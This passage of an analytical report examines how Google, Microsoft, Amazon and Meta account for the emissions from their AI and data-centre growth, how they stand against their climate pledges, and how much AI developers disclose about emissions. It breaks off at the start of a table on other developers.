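Google's figures show how much a revision can affect the apparent growth in emissions. Google first reported 11.5 Mt for 2024 on the measure it uses for its climate goal, according to Trellis' *Google holds to ambitious 2030 net-zero goal despite another big emissions hike* (2025). For 2025, the trade publication ESG Dive reports an 18% rise, with scope 3 making up 80% of the total. Scopes 1 and 2 came to 2.9 Mt, so the total must have been about 14.5 Mt, which implies about 12.3 Mt for 2024. Comparing the 2025 total with the 11.5 Mt first reported for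 2024 would give a rise of 26% instead of 18%.

### What the building boom adds

Microsoft's emissions from capital goods rose 44%, from 6.29 Mt in fiscal 2024 to 9.04 Mt in fiscal 2025, while its electricity use grew 24%. Capital goods now make up half of its scope 3 emissions and are more than three times its market-based scope 1 and 2 emissions combined. Total scope 3 emissions rose by 1.95 Mt, less than the 2.75 Mt rise in capital goods, mainly because Microsoft's estimates for the use of its devices and for purchased goods and services fell.

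Part of the jump comes from a timing rule. Financial accountants spread the cost of a server over several years, but the GHG Protocol counts all the emissions from making it in the year of purchase. A building boom therefore raises reported emissions immediately, and the figure would drop quickly if Microsoft stopped expanding. A single year's figure is a poor guide to a data centre's lifetime emissions, but a company still building at this pace in 2030 will have the resulting emissions in its 2030 total.

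Google's figures are very similar. Its emissions from capital goods and the use of its consumer devices were 6.3 Mt in 2024, as first reported, and 8.98 Mt in 2025. Alphabet combines the two categories for business confidentiality, but the devices account for little of the total. The Heart of Tech's newsletter article *Google's Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two* puts data centre construction at roughly 2.3 Mt in 2025. Most of the remaining 6.7 Mt or so presumably came from servers and network equipment.

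### Chips and Asian power grids

Emissions from a chip factory's electricity count as scope 2 for the manufacturer and scope 3 for the buyer. A wind farm in Texas can lower Google's market-based emissions there, but it doesn't reduce emissions from the electricity used by a factory in Taiwan.

Google's own operations show how hard it is to buy clean power in the region. These figures are calculated from Ernst & Young's review:

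| Alphabet, 2025 | North America | Asia-Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its electricity use | 74% | 10% |
| Electricity covered by renewables | 90% | 15% |
| Grid emissions per MWh | 0.36 tonnes | 0.50 tonnes |
| Share of its market-based scope 2 emissions | 28% | 67% |

If one of the world's richest companies can cover only 15% of its electricity there, its suppliers are likely to struggle too. The regional average includes countries without large chip factories, so it is only a rough guide to the power those factories use.

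Since 2023, Google has asked key suppliers to commit to using only renewable electricity for its products by 2029, Trellis reports. It is also developing 1 GW of solar power in Taiwan and may offer some of it to suppliers. Kate Brandt, Google's chief sustainability officer, said that many key suppliers had signed the commitment, but the company has no public target for how many should sign.

Running a chip still usually causes more emissions over its lifetime than making it. In *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware*, Schneider, Xu and colleagues at Google (2025) followed five models of the company's AI chips from raw materials to disposal. The electricity used to run the chips caused more than 70% of their lifetime emissions, and emissions per unit of computing fell by a factor of three between the oldest and newest designs. Although the study comes from the chips' designer, it uses manufacturing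 data that outsiders rarely see. Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) call it the most comprehensive analysis of AI hardware to date in *Misinformation by Omission*, a paper critical of the industry's secrecy.

The accounting method can reverse that order. Capital goods account for 43% of Microsoft's combined emissions from capital goods and electricity when electricity is measured by the location-based method, but 77% under the market-based method. As a company buys more clean power, hardware and construction make up a larger share of its reported footprint.

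### The boundary of Google's figure

Google calls the total it uses for its climate goal "ambition-based". This total includes all scope 1 and market-based scope 2 emissions but leaves out some food purchases and some of Alphabet's other goods and services. According to ESG Dive, Google says it excludes these purchases because they are peripheral to its core business or because it has little power to reduce their emissions. Google also lowers the total with clean-energy certificates for part of its suppliers' electricity and with certificates for sustainable aviation fuel.

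Microsoft makes similar but smaller adjustments for fuel certificates and for renewable electricity matched to its customers' devices. The choice of boundary changes which company looks worse:

| Total emissions | Google, 2025 | Microsoft, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own boundary for its climate goal | about 14.5 Mt | 20.3 Mt |
| Full inventory, market-based electricity | 18.8 Mt | 21.1 Mt |
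| Full inventory, location-based electricity | 31.2 Mt | 30.4 Mt |

Google emits nearly 30% less than Microsoft by the first measure but slightly more by the last. However, Google's reporting year ends six months later, which affects the comparison because both companies are growing so fast.

Google can defend leaving out purchases it hardly influences, because a target should direct effort to where it can have an effect. The SBTi's older rules also let companies leave up to a third of scope 3 emissions out of a near-term target. Under the stricter Version 2.0, a target must cover any category that makes up at least 5% of a company's scope 3 emissions. Purchased goods and services make up 25% of Alphabet's, so Google would have to include more of them or show that it can't influence them.

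### The dispute over 51% and 65%

Which emissions Google counts became a public issue in 2025. Google had reported a 51% rise in emissions between 2019 and 2024. The Kairos Fellowship, an American campaign group, put the rise at 65% in *Google's Eco-failures* (2025), using data from the appendices of Google's own reports.

Environmental Health News' *Google's emissions spike faster than reported* attributes the gap to the choice between market-based and location-based electricity. That is the main cause, but the campaigners' total also includes the scope 3 emissions that Google leaves out. The gap is much larger in tonnes than the percentages suggest:

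| Measure | 2019 (calculated) | 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's ambition-based total | 7.6 Mt | 11.5 Mt | 3.9 Mt, or 51% |
| Kairos's total | 14.2 Mt | 23.4 Mt (calculated) | 9.2 Mt, or 65% |

Google told Computer Weekly that the analysis "distorts the facts". The company said that it follows the GHG Protocol, that a third party checks its emissions and that the SBTi has validated its target (Computer Weekly, *Google slams claims it's 'misleading' the public with its GHG emissions data*). It added that its data centre emissions had fallen by 12% that year and that it had brought more than 25 clean energy projects online.

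The reply is right that Google broke no accounting rule, and Google had published the figures the campaigners used. But the GHG Protocol requires both electricity figures, so following it doesn't show which one better describes the trend. Ernst & Young's independent review for 2025 covers Alphabet's full inventory but excludes its climate ambitions and its progress towards them, including the ambition-based total.

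Kairos Fellowship's other headline figure, a 1,515% rise since 2010, is much less reliable than the 65% figure. Google changed its scope 3 method in 2018 without recalculating the earlier years, so part of the 1,515% rise may come from counting more emissions, as Kairos acknowledges. The 65% figure starts after the change.

### A rented training run

Renting computing raises a different boundary problem. Suppose a developer trains a model for three months in a cloud company's data centre, using 50,000 MWh from a grid that emits 0.35 tonnes per MWh. Making the servers caused 10,000 tonnes of emissions, and they will last five years, so three months of use accounts for a twentieth of that.

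| Source | The run's emissions | Cloud company's accounts | Developer's accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 17,500 tonnes | Scope 2 | Scope 3 |
| Making the servers | 500 tonnes | Scope 3, as part of the 10,000 tonnes in the year of purchase | Scope 3 |

The same 17,500 tonnes also appear in the power company's scope 1, and a bank that later uses the model should include a tiny share of them in its scope 3. The GHG Protocol deliberately allows this overlap. To cut the emissions, the power company can close a gas plant, the cloud company can buy clean power, and the developer can train a smaller model or choose a region with a cleaner grid. A national inventory counts the tonnes once, at the power plant.

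If a developer doesn't publish its emissions from rented computing, they are still included in the cloud company's total, but outsiders can't see which customer caused them. Microsoft breaks down its electricity emissions by region but not by customer, so a reader can't tell whether a particular developer accounts for 2% of them or 20%. The large cloud companies give customers estimates of the emissions from the computing they rent, so a developer that publishes nothing may well have a figure it could publish.

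A developer's scope 2 emissions would jump if it switched from rented servers to its own, even if it did the same amount of computing. When Alphabet puts its own servers in someone else's data centre, for example, it counts the servers' electricity in scope 2 and only the electricity for cooling and lighting in scope 3.

### Figures for a model or a prompt

Some developers publish emissions for a single model instead of the whole company. Meta reported 11,390 tonnes of emissions for training its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. This is a location-based estimate for the electricity, and Meta gave the market-based figure as zero. The estimate excludes emissions from making the chips and from running the models after training. Microsoft's capital goods for one year caused nearly 800 times the emissions that Meta estimated for this training.

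Only outside estimates of emissions exist for most leading models. *Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on open-source AI, lists training emissions and marks which figures come from the developers. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it gives only an estimated range of 4,240 to 18,870 tonnes.

Google published the best-known figure for a single use of AI in August 2025. Elsworth and colleagues, in *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity and caused 0.03 grams of CO2e. They counted the AI chips, the computers that support them, idle machines, cooling and a share of the emissions from making the hardware. They left out training, the user's device and the internet connection. The carbon figure is market-based. At Alphabet's average location-based rate for 2025,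 the electricity alone would cause about 0.08 grams.

Multiplying this figure by the number of prompts would not give Google's AI emissions, because a median does not reflect how much energy the heaviest users consume. If nine people each send a prompt that uses 0.24 Wh and a tenth sets an AI agent to work on a task that uses 100 Wh, the median is still 0.24 Wh. Multiplying it by ten gives 2.4 Wh, but the real total is about 102 Wh. The figure also leaves out most of what Google does with its data centres. A billion median prompts a day would use about 0.09 TWh a year, or 0.2% of Alphabet's electricity.

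Mistral, a French developer, published a broader study in July 2025 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency. Training its Mistral Large 2 model and running it for 18 months caused an estimated 20,400 tonnes of CO2e emissions, including those from manufacturing servers. Generating a page-long answer of 400 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) caused an estimated 1.14 grams. That is 38 times Google's figure, but the two aren't directly comparable because the studies counted different sources of emissions and measured different kinds of answer. Mistral's total emissions can't be calculated from the study because it covers only one of the company's models.

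### Disclosure since 2022

These publications went against a trend toward less disclosure. Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022. By early 2025, developers of most new models released too little information for outsiders even to estimate these figures.

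They also looked at traffic in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models with no environmental disclosure handled 84% of the tokens, and models with direct disclosure handled only 2%. OpenRouter's customers are not typical of the public. The count also predates the Google and Mistral studies, but these would not have changed it much because each covers only one product or model.

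Secrecy can hurt the companies too. Of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated that a query takes 3 Wh or ten times as much energy as a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim to an offhand remark by Alphabet's chairman, who had no inside knowledge of ChatGPT, and a 2009 Google blog post. Google's later figure for Gemini is a twelfth of 3 Wh. Gemini is a different product, but the lower figure suggests that developers with efficient systems can benefit from publishing their energy use.

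### Proposals for counting AI use

Companies that buy AI services need figures for their own scope 3 accounts, and their demand may do more than public criticism to get developers to disclose. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) proposes three levels of detail for them, depending on the data they have. Its example is a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model:

| Method | Data needed | Estimate |
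|---|---|---|
| Spending | Amount paid | 13.4 tonnes |
| Activity | Number of tokens and modelled energy use | 3.7–5.4 tonnes |
| Provider | The developer's own figures per token | 3.2–4.5 tonnes |

In this example, the spending method's estimate is up to four times the provider method's, though the spending method could underestimate emissions if a developer sold its services below cost. The most accurate method depends on data that developers of leading models mostly don't publish. One missing number is how many tokens a model will process over its lifetime, which determines how much of the training emissions to assign to each customer. Depending on the number assumed, training accounts for 32% to 56% of the example's footprint.

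Open models need a different solution because anyone can download and adapt them, and the original developer's figures don't cover that work. Raza and colleagues calculate that 146 known adaptations of Meta's Llama 3 could together have taken between half and three times as much computing as the original training. The range is wide because few people report the computing they use for adaptations. Raza and colleagues propose a voluntary scheme in which a standard set of emissions data would accompany each model and public dashboards would add up the totals.

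The GHG Protocol is also revising its scope 3 standard, which dates from 2011. Under proposals from its working group, companies would have to report at least 95% of their required scope 3 emissions and show figures based on specific supplier data separately from those based on averages. Readers could then see how much of Microsoft's or Google's hardware total is estimated from industry averages. The 95% rule would apply to the inventory, so Google could still use a narrower total for its climate goal. A developer that publishes no inventory would not be affected unless a law or a customer required it to report.

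## Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta measured against their pledges

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all publish emissions inventories, and all four emit far more than they did in the base years of their climate pledges. The table compares each company's latest total with what it would be if the company had cut the same number of tonnes every year since its base year to meet its target on time.

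| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Halve emissions and reach net zero by 2030 | Carbon negative by 2030 | Net zero by 2040 | Net zero by 2030 |
| Date of pledge | 2021 | January 2020 | September 2019 | September 2020 |
| Base year | 2019 | Fiscal 2020 | 2019 | 2021, for its supporting targets |
| Base-year emissions | about 8.0 Mt | 12.9 Mt | 51.2 Mt | about 5.8 Mt |
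| Latest emissions | about 14.5 Mt | 20.3 Mt | 80.9 Mt | 11.9 Mt |
| Change in one year | +18% | +25% | +16% | +45% |
| Change since base year | +81% | +58% | +58% | +105% (scope 3) |
| Straight line in 2025 | 5.8 Mt | 9.7 Mt | 38.0 Mt | 5.8 Mt |
| Latest emissions ÷ line | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| SBTi validation | Yes | An older target only | None | Scopes 1 and 2 |

Google's line falls from 8.0 Mt in 2019 to 4.0 Mt in 2030. Six of those eleven years had passed by 2025, so the line stood at 8.0 − (4.0 × 6/11) = 5.8 Mt. Microsoft's line also falls by half by 2030, because the company originally pledged to cut its emissions by more than half. Amazon has not said how much it will cut its emissions before it balances the rest, so its line is based on an assumed 90% cut by 2040.

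Meta's line is flat because its supporting target for scope 3 is to emit no more in 2030 than in 2021. The 5.8 Mt figure is an estimate that treats nearly all of Meta's net footprint as scope 3. If the line instead fell to a 90% cut by 2030, Meta's emissions would be more than three times the permitted level.

All the totals use market-based electricity figures and each company's own reporting boundaries. Microsoft's figure is for the year to June 2025, so it leaves out six months of growth that the others include.

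### Google's halving target

Google made two climate pledges for 2030. In September 2020 it promised to run on carbon-free electricity every hour on every grid where it operates. A year later it promised to reach net zero by halving its emissions from their 2019 level and removing an amount equal to the rest.

Google's emissions rose by 11% in 2024 and 18% in 2025, according to Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* (2026). Its supply-chain emissions alone rose by 25% in 2025, and some news reports give that figure instead. Quartz (2026), for example, lists it alongside Amazon's 16%, which covers Amazon's whole footprint.

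Supply-chain emissions are also why Google is now so far from its target. Its scope 3 emissions, within the boundary it sets, were about 11.6 Mt in 2025, nearly three times its 4.0 Mt target for total emissions. Eliminating all emissions from its offices and data centres would therefore not be enough to meet the target. To reach 4.0 Mt, Google would have to cut its total emissions by 72% in five years, or about 23% a year.

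Google is closer to its hourly goal but is also falling behind on it. Its carbon-free share was 66% in 2024, so the share would have to rise by nearly six percentage points a year to meet the goal. Google would have to achieve this while its electricity use grows quickly, and every new data centre needs clean power at night and on still days before the share can rise.

Google has kept both dates and the size of the cut, but it now describes the goals less firmly. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026) calls both goals "moonshots" and writes that Google was clear from the start that they were "intentionally aspirational". That description is fair for the hourly goal, which Google's chief executive called a moonshot when he announced it. It fits the halving target less well, because Google submitted that target to the SBTi for validation.

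### Microsoft's carbon-negative pledge

In January 2020 Microsoft promised that by 2030 it would cut its emissions by more than half and remove more carbon than it emitted. It also promised that by 2050 it would remove all the carbon it had emitted, directly or through its electricity use, since its founding in 1975.

By Microsoft's own criteria, its emissions rose from 12.9 Mt in fiscal 2020 to 20.3 Mt in fiscal 2025. Its full inventory under the GHG Protocol rose from 13.1 to 21.1 Mt, or 62%. With location-based accounting for electricity, emissions rose from 16.9 to 30.4 Mt, or 80%. All three calculations use figures from Microsoft's data sheet.

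The 25% jump in the last year overstates how fast Microsoft's actual emissions grew. Scope 2 accounted for 2.4 Mt of the 4.1 Mt increase, mostly because Microsoft stopped using spot certificates. Without those certificates, the fiscal 2024 total would have been roughly 18.4 Mt, and the rise about 10%.

Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* keeps the 2030 date, but its summary of the pledge describes reducing emissions "wherever possible" and removing what remains, without giving a percentage. The omission matters because halving emissions was the part of the pledge that limited them; a company can be carbon negative at any level of emissions if it buys enough removals.

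In 2019 the SBTi validated an earlier Microsoft target covering renewable electricity and scope 3 emissions per dollar of revenue. Microsoft's scope 3 emissions per dollar have fallen 26% since fiscal 2020, while its total scope 3 emissions have risen 46%. In 2024 the SBTi removed Microsoft's separate commitment to set a net-zero target, after the deadline for submitting one passed.

#### Clean power and carbon removal

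Microsoft is also changing what it counts as clean power. It now wants to add all forms of "carbon-free electricity", which it defines to include renewables, nuclear power and fossil fuel plants with complete carbon capture. Nuclear plants could help it cover the hours when wind and solar farms produce little.

Other changes look more like a retreat. *Microsoft’s Clean Energy Reversal Collides with Virginia’s Climate Goals* (Paullin, 2026) describes the company as backpedalling on a key climate promise during Virginia's data-centre boom. Microsoft rejects the general charge. In *Responsibly building the AI future*, the report's foreword, Smith and Nakagawa (2026) write that they are refining their strategies as conditions change and that this "does not mean we are lowering our ambition".

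Microsoft is by far the largest corporate buyer of carbon removal. In fiscal 2025 it contracted for more than 45 million tonnes from 29 projects on five continents. Most of its portfolio comes from planting or restoring forests and from burning plant matter for energy and storing the carbon dioxide underground. The second method removes carbon because the plants took it from the air as they grew.

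The projects will deliver the 45 Mt of removals over three decades, or about 1.5 Mt a year on average, and earlier contracts add to that. Microsoft will need more than 20 Mt of removals for 2030 alone if it still emits 20 Mt that year, or about 6.4 Mt if it halves its emissions as it first promised.

The main obstacle is probably finding enough good-quality carbon removal by 2030, rather than paying for it. New projects take years to build, and forests take decades to grow. At an assumed $200 a tonne, removing 20.3 Mt would cost about $4 billion, or 1.4% of Microsoft's revenue in fiscal 2025.

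News reports in 2026 suggested that Microsoft was pausing its purchases. Melanie Nakagawa, its chief sustainability officer, said there had been "no change" to its interest, according to Trellis' *Microsoft adjusts climate agenda as emissions leap* (2026). Her answer didn't cover amounts, so the volume of new contracts in next year's report will be better evidence of whether it has paused.

### Amazon's Climate Pledge

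Amazon founded the Climate Pledge in 2019 with Global Optimism, a climate organisation. By the end of 2025, 656 companies had signed it. Signatories promise to measure and report their emissions regularly and to reach net zero by 2040, ten years before the Paris Agreement's most ambitious timetable. The pledge does not require a particular cut by 2030 or any other year before 2040.

Amazon reports emissions of 80.85 Mt for 2025, up from 51.17 Mt in 2019. It calculated the figures for 2022 onwards with an updated method, so the 58% increase is less exact than it looks. The total also covers vans, warehouses and shops, and Amazon does not give a separate figure for its cloud business. The breakdown still shows the effect of the building boom:

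| Amazon's emissions | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct operations (scope 1) | 15.13 Mt | 15.37 Mt | +2% |
| Purchased electricity (scope 2) | 2.80 Mt | 3.74 Mt | +34% |
| Capital goods, such as servers and buildings | 11.82 Mt | 16.96 Mt | +43% |
| Rest of scope 3 | 39.80 Mt | 44.78 Mt | +13% |

Capital goods account for 45% of the year's increase. The trend is unlikely to reverse soon, since Amazon's sustainability chief, Kara Hurst, said that data centres would keep emissions rising for years (McDonnell, 2026, *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says*).

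Amazon counts the full life-cycle emissions of only its own-brand products, and the *Unsustainability Report*, a 2024 critique of the company, puts these at 1% of its sales. Its competitors Target and Walmart also count products from other brands. The omission matters little for emissions from AI, but it leaves a large part of Amazon's retail footprint out of the 80.85 Mt.

Amazon also plans to balance its remaining emissions partly by reducing deforestation and destroying potent greenhouse gases such as old refrigerants. These projects can do a great deal of good, but they prevent emissions elsewhere and take no carbon out of the air. Under the UN expert group's rules, Amazon could not use them to balance carbon dioxide from the fossil fuels it still uses.

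#### Dropped goals and a new one

In 2023 Amazon dropped "Shipment Zero", its goal of making half its shipments net zero by 2030. The same year, the SBTi removed Amazon from its list of companies committed to setting targets because Amazon had not submitted targets in time for validation. *How Amazon's new climate target helps its fossil fuel expansion frenzy* (Joshi, 2026) describes this as the loss of a certification, but the SBTi had never validated a target for Amazon.

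Amazon met one interim goal in 2023, seven years before its original date of 2030, when it first matched all its electricity use with renewable purchases. It has since said it will report its share of carbon-free energy, which includes the nuclear power it is buying.

In November 2026 Amazon set a new carbon target for 2030. Hurst (2026), in *Amazon sets goal to cut electricity carbon intensity 65% by 2030*, announced that each unit of electricity Amazon uses would cause 65% less carbon than in 2019. Clancy (2026), in *Behind Amazon's new carbon-intensity pledge*, notes that the goal covers all its operations rather than only data centres. It limits the carbon per unit but not the total:

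2030 emissions = 2019 emissions × 0.35 × growth in electricity use

Amazon's market-based electricity emissions were 5.5 Mt in 2019. If it uses five times as much electricity in 2030 as it did in 2019, the target allows 5.5 × 0.35 × 5 = 9.6 Mt, more than two and a half times the 2025 figure. Emissions would be lower than in 2019 only if electricity use rose to less than 2.9 times its 2019 level.

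Joshi argues that Amazon seems to have met this target five years ago. Amazon's published figures suggest that it has likely met the target by now, if not earlier. Its electricity emissions in 2025 were 68% of their 2019 level, so if its electricity use has roughly doubled, its emissions per unit of electricity have fallen by about 65%. Its electricity use has very probably more than doubled, since revenue rose by 156% over the period and Amazon says it added more data-centre capacity in 2025 than any other company.

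This assumes that the target uses market-based figures. A location-based target would be much harder to meet, because Amazon would have to wait for grids to become cleaner or expand where they are already clean. Joshi's main objection is that Amazon could meet a market-based target even if its electricity became dirtier between now and 2030.

### Meta reconsiders its dates

Meta promised in 2020 to reach net zero across its value chain in 2030. It later added two supporting targets with a 2021 base year: a validated 42% cut in scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030, and a limit on scope 3 emissions.

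*Meta contemplates net-zero timeline reset* (Clancy, 2026) reports that Meta's net emissions rose 45% in 2025 to 11.9 Mt, or 21.7 Mt with location-based accounting for electricity. Emissions from capital goods rose 58%, and those from purchased goods and services rose 36%. To return to its 2021 level, Meta would have to halve its scope 3 emissions in five years.

Clancy judges Meta to be far behind on all its pledges. Whether this is true for scopes 1 and 2 probably depends on the accounting method. Meta has matched all its electricity use with clean power since 2020, so its market-based figure should be low, and it says its operational emissions have fallen steadily since 2021. But its electricity footprint grew by almost 38% in 2025, slightly faster than its electricity consumption, which grew by 35%.

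In November 2026, Meta became the first of the four to say publicly that it might change the dates of its climate goals. Its executives Rachel Peterson and Blair Swedeen wrote that they were re-evaluating timelines and interim milestones, including the 2030 date for net zero and the company's near-term intensity targets. They had expected steady growth and falling clean-energy costs when they set the goals, and they gave no date for a decision.

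A company that admits a target no longer fits its plans is being more honest than one that keeps a date it can't meet. Meta's announcement also gives investors and customers four years' notice. Its value beyond that will depend on the new targets. A later date with yearly limits on total emissions could be worth more than the current pledge, while a switch to intensity targets would let total emissions keep growing.

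### New gas plants for data centres

All four companies now have some connection to new gas power, though the projects differ in size and certainty.

Meta's are the largest with published figures. Harder (2026), in *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%*, lists three:

- In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is pursuing seven gas-fired units with more than 5,200 MW of capacity to serve Meta's data centres.
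- In Ohio, regulators have approved a 200 MW gas plant for Meta.
- In Utah, a 521 MW gas project for Meta is under construction, according to the research firm Cleanview.

If the Louisiana units ran at 60% of capacity, they would generate about 27 TWh a year. At 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, they would emit roughly 11 Mt a year, nearly as much as Meta's whole net footprint in 2025.

Those emissions might barely appear in Meta's accounts. Entergy would count them in its scope 1, and Meta could cover the electricity with clean-power contracts in its market-based scope 2 figure. Meta's location-based figure would show only part of them, because it uses the average for the whole grid. A reader who looks only at these two scope 2 totals could miss a very large new source of emissions, so the company-level test needs a separate question about gas plants.

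Microsoft has agreed to work with the oil company Chevron on a gas plant in West Texas that would supply a dedicated data-centre campus, Quartz reports. Microsoft has also turned to gas for several other proposed projects. When Trellis asked how this fitted with the company's climate goals, Nakagawa said that meeting future demand would take long-term investment in energy systems.

In 2025, the Indiana utility group NiSource announced plans for two gas plants with a combined capacity of about 2.6 GW, along with batteries, to supply Amazon. S&P Global (2026) interprets the jump in Amazon's scope 2 emissions as a sign that the company is relying partly on conventional power plants while it expands.

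Google has been more cautious. In 2025 it agreed to buy most of the output of a planned gas plant in Illinois, which will have a capacity of about 400 MW and is supposed to capture around 90% of its carbon dioxide. But Brandt told Trellis that Google had not ruled out ordinary gas power in the short term, given "market realities" and gas's role in keeping grids reliable.

The companies present gas as a way to get power while clean projects wait for grid connections. They may intend to use it that way, but owners usually expect a gas plant to run for decades. A plant that opens in 2029 would be one year old in 2030, the target year for Google, Microsoft and Meta, and eleven in 2040, the target year for Amazon. For the plant to be a temporary measure, someone would have to set a closing date in advance, limit it to backup use or add carbon capture.

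### The companies' defence

The amount of clean power the companies buy is serious evidence in their favor. Google signed contracts for more than 12 GW in 2025, its highest total for any year and more than in the previous two years combined, according to Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026). It has contracted for nearly 35 GW since 2010. Microsoft has contracts for up to 40 GW, Amazon for 42 GW and Meta for more than 30 GW.

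The companies' totals add up to nearly 150 GW, although they include projects that don't exist yet, and Google's includes storage. Amazon expects its projects to generate 131 TWh a year, three and a half times the electricity Microsoft used in fiscal 2025. Few other buyers could sign contracts of this size, and some of the plants would probably not have found financing without these contracts. The companies also back technologies that may matter more later, such as small nuclear reactors, advanced geothermal plants and fusion.

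Much of this power is not yet available. Only 19 of Microsoft's 40 GW are running, and less than half of Meta's 30 GW. Developers wait years for permits and grid connections, which technology companies cannot grant. Brandt writes that Google is building AI infrastructure faster than grids are becoming cleaner. In Asia, where much of Google's supply chain is, land is scarce and construction is expensive. The companies could reasonably expect their reported electricity emissions to fall once the delayed plants open.

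Those delays explain less of the gap than the companies imply, because most of their reported emissions are elsewhere. The next table removes all purchased electricity from each total (for Google, all of scopes 1 and 2):

| | Latest emissions | Without these emissions | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 14.5 Mt | 11.6 Mt | 5.8 Mt |
| Microsoft | 20.3 Mt | 17.6 Mt | 9.7 Mt |
| Amazon | 80.9 Mt | 77.1 Mt | 38.0 Mt |

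Every company's emissions would still be about twice the level its pledge implies, including Meta's, since nearly all of Meta's net footprint is already scope 3. Cleaner grids would help in Taiwan and South Korea, where suppliers make the chips, but most of the 150 GW is elsewhere.

#### Growth without more operational emissions

Google's best evidence is that it cut its operational emissions by 2% in 2025 while its electricity use rose by 37%. Its operational emissions per unit of electricity therefore fell by 28%. Brandt takes this as proof that Google can grow without increasing its carbon footprint.

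The 2% fall is in market-based emissions, which reflect Google's electricity contracts. Location-based electricity emissions could have stayed level only if the grids Google uses had become 27% cleaner in a year, which is very unlikely. Still, Google says its contracts are for new clean power, which makes the fall much more meaningful than one achieved by buying old certificates. It shows that a company can keep one part of its footprint level during a boom. Google's supply-chain emissions rose by 25% in the same year, so this doesn't hold for its footprint as a whole.

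#### Emissions per unit

Amazon points out that its emissions per dollar of revenue have fallen by 38% since 2019 and its emissions per shipped package by 39%. Microsoft's emissions per dollar fell by 18% between fiscal 2020 and 2025. Amazon's data centres use 14 units of electricity for cooling and other overheads for every 100 that reach the computing equipment, compared with an average of 25 for public clouds and 63 for companies' own server rooms. If customers are going to use the computing anyway, it is better for the climate that they use it in Amazon's data centres.

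Falling emissions per dollar are a good argument against the idea that the companies are careless, but they don't bring the companies closer to absolute targets. The argument also weakened in the latest year. Amazon's emissions per dollar rose by 3%, the first increase since it started tracking the figure in 2019, and Microsoft's rose by 10%, largely because of its change in certificates. Amazon also switched in its latest report from emissions per dollar of merchandise sold to emissions per dollar of revenue, which it says fits independent reporting standards better. The new measure suits Amazon because cloud sales, its fastest-growing business, count towards revenue but not merchandise.

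#### An early peak

Amazon says it expected from the beginning that growth could raise its emissions for a time before they fell. The accounting rules partly support this, because reported emissions from capital goods would drop sharply if the building boom ended before 2030.

But carbon dioxide stays in the air, so emissions in the years before the drop also matter. Between 2020 and 2025, Amazon emitted about 413 Mt, compared with 261 Mt on a straight-line path to a 90% cut. The excess of 152 Mt equals almost two years of its current emissions. Microsoft exceeded its own straight-line path by about 25 Mt over five years. Meeting their targets on time would not make up for these excess emissions.

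#### The risk of punishing ambition

The companies could also say that critics single them out because they promised more than others and published the results. Critics can draw on Google's 2019 baseline, Microsoft's regional tables and Meta's admission about 2030. A company that set no target and reported nothing would have no missed target to explain. If ambitious pledges bring bad publicity, future AI developers may decide not to make any. Brandt argues that the "moonshots" pushed Google to do more than it otherwise would have, and the growth in its clean-power contracts makes that believable.

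Google's missed target is no worse than another developer's silence. But the pledges brought the companies good publicity, a good reputation with employees and customers, and influence over the rules, so it is reasonable to ask for the results they promised.

### The company-level test applied

On the four conditions that are easiest to check from public data, the companies compare as follows:

| Condition | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Meta |
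|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total emissions are falling | No | No | No | No |
| Absolute interim target | Yes, for 2030 | Yes, in the 2020 pledge | No | Yes, for 2030 but under review |
| Target covers the value chain | Mostly | Almost entirely | Omits most products sold | Yes |
| No new gas plants without carbon capture for its data centres | So far, but not ruled out | No | No | No |

A company must meet every condition to pass, and all four fail because their emissions are rising. The other rows show different weaknesses. Google has the clearest target but excludes some purchases, so the target covers about 77% of its full market-based inventory, compared with 96% for Microsoft. Amazon has the latest target date, 2040, and no absolute limit on emissions before then, which makes its pledge the hardest to break in the meantime.

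On present trends, all four companies would also fail if measured from a later base year. In UNEP's lowest-overshoot scenario, world emissions fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030. The same cut would limit Google to about 11.9 Mt in 2030, Microsoft to 16.6 Mt, Amazon to 66.3 Mt and Meta to 9.8 Mt. These limits are far looser than the original pledges, and Google's is three times its target. Yet Amazon expects its emissions to rise for years, and the other three are still expanding their data centres.

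NewClimate Institute reached a similar judgement using a different method. In June 2025, it published a tech-sector edition of its Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor with the campaign group Carbon Market Watch, covering these four companies and Apple. The Monitor used each company's published information to grade it on transparency (how much it discloses) and integrity (how good its targets and measures are). It looked most closely at the changes that matter for the sector, such as clean power for data centres and suppliers.

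No company's climate strategy was rated above "moderate", the middle of the scale. The researchers concluded that the companies' emissions targets had lost much of their meaning as electricity demand grew. They were more positive about work on hourly matching and considered Google a leader in it.

Such grades involve judgement and rely on what companies choose to publish, but they can reflect differences that emissions totals don't show, such as whether a company buys new clean power close to its data centres or cheap certificates from far away. The monitor was published before the companies reported their 2025 emissions, which rose by 16% to 45% at the three that report by calendar year.

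## OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other developers

OpenAI and Anthropic had not set climate targets by August 2026, so the SBTi had no targets to validate. They had not published their emissions or a sustainability report either, as Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) found in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*. SpaceX, which took over xAI in early 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI, did not address emissions in the filing for its stock-market listing, although it did add water scarcity as a business risk.

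Other developers range from full company reports to almost nothing:

| Developer | Emissions figures | Climate target |
|---|---|---|
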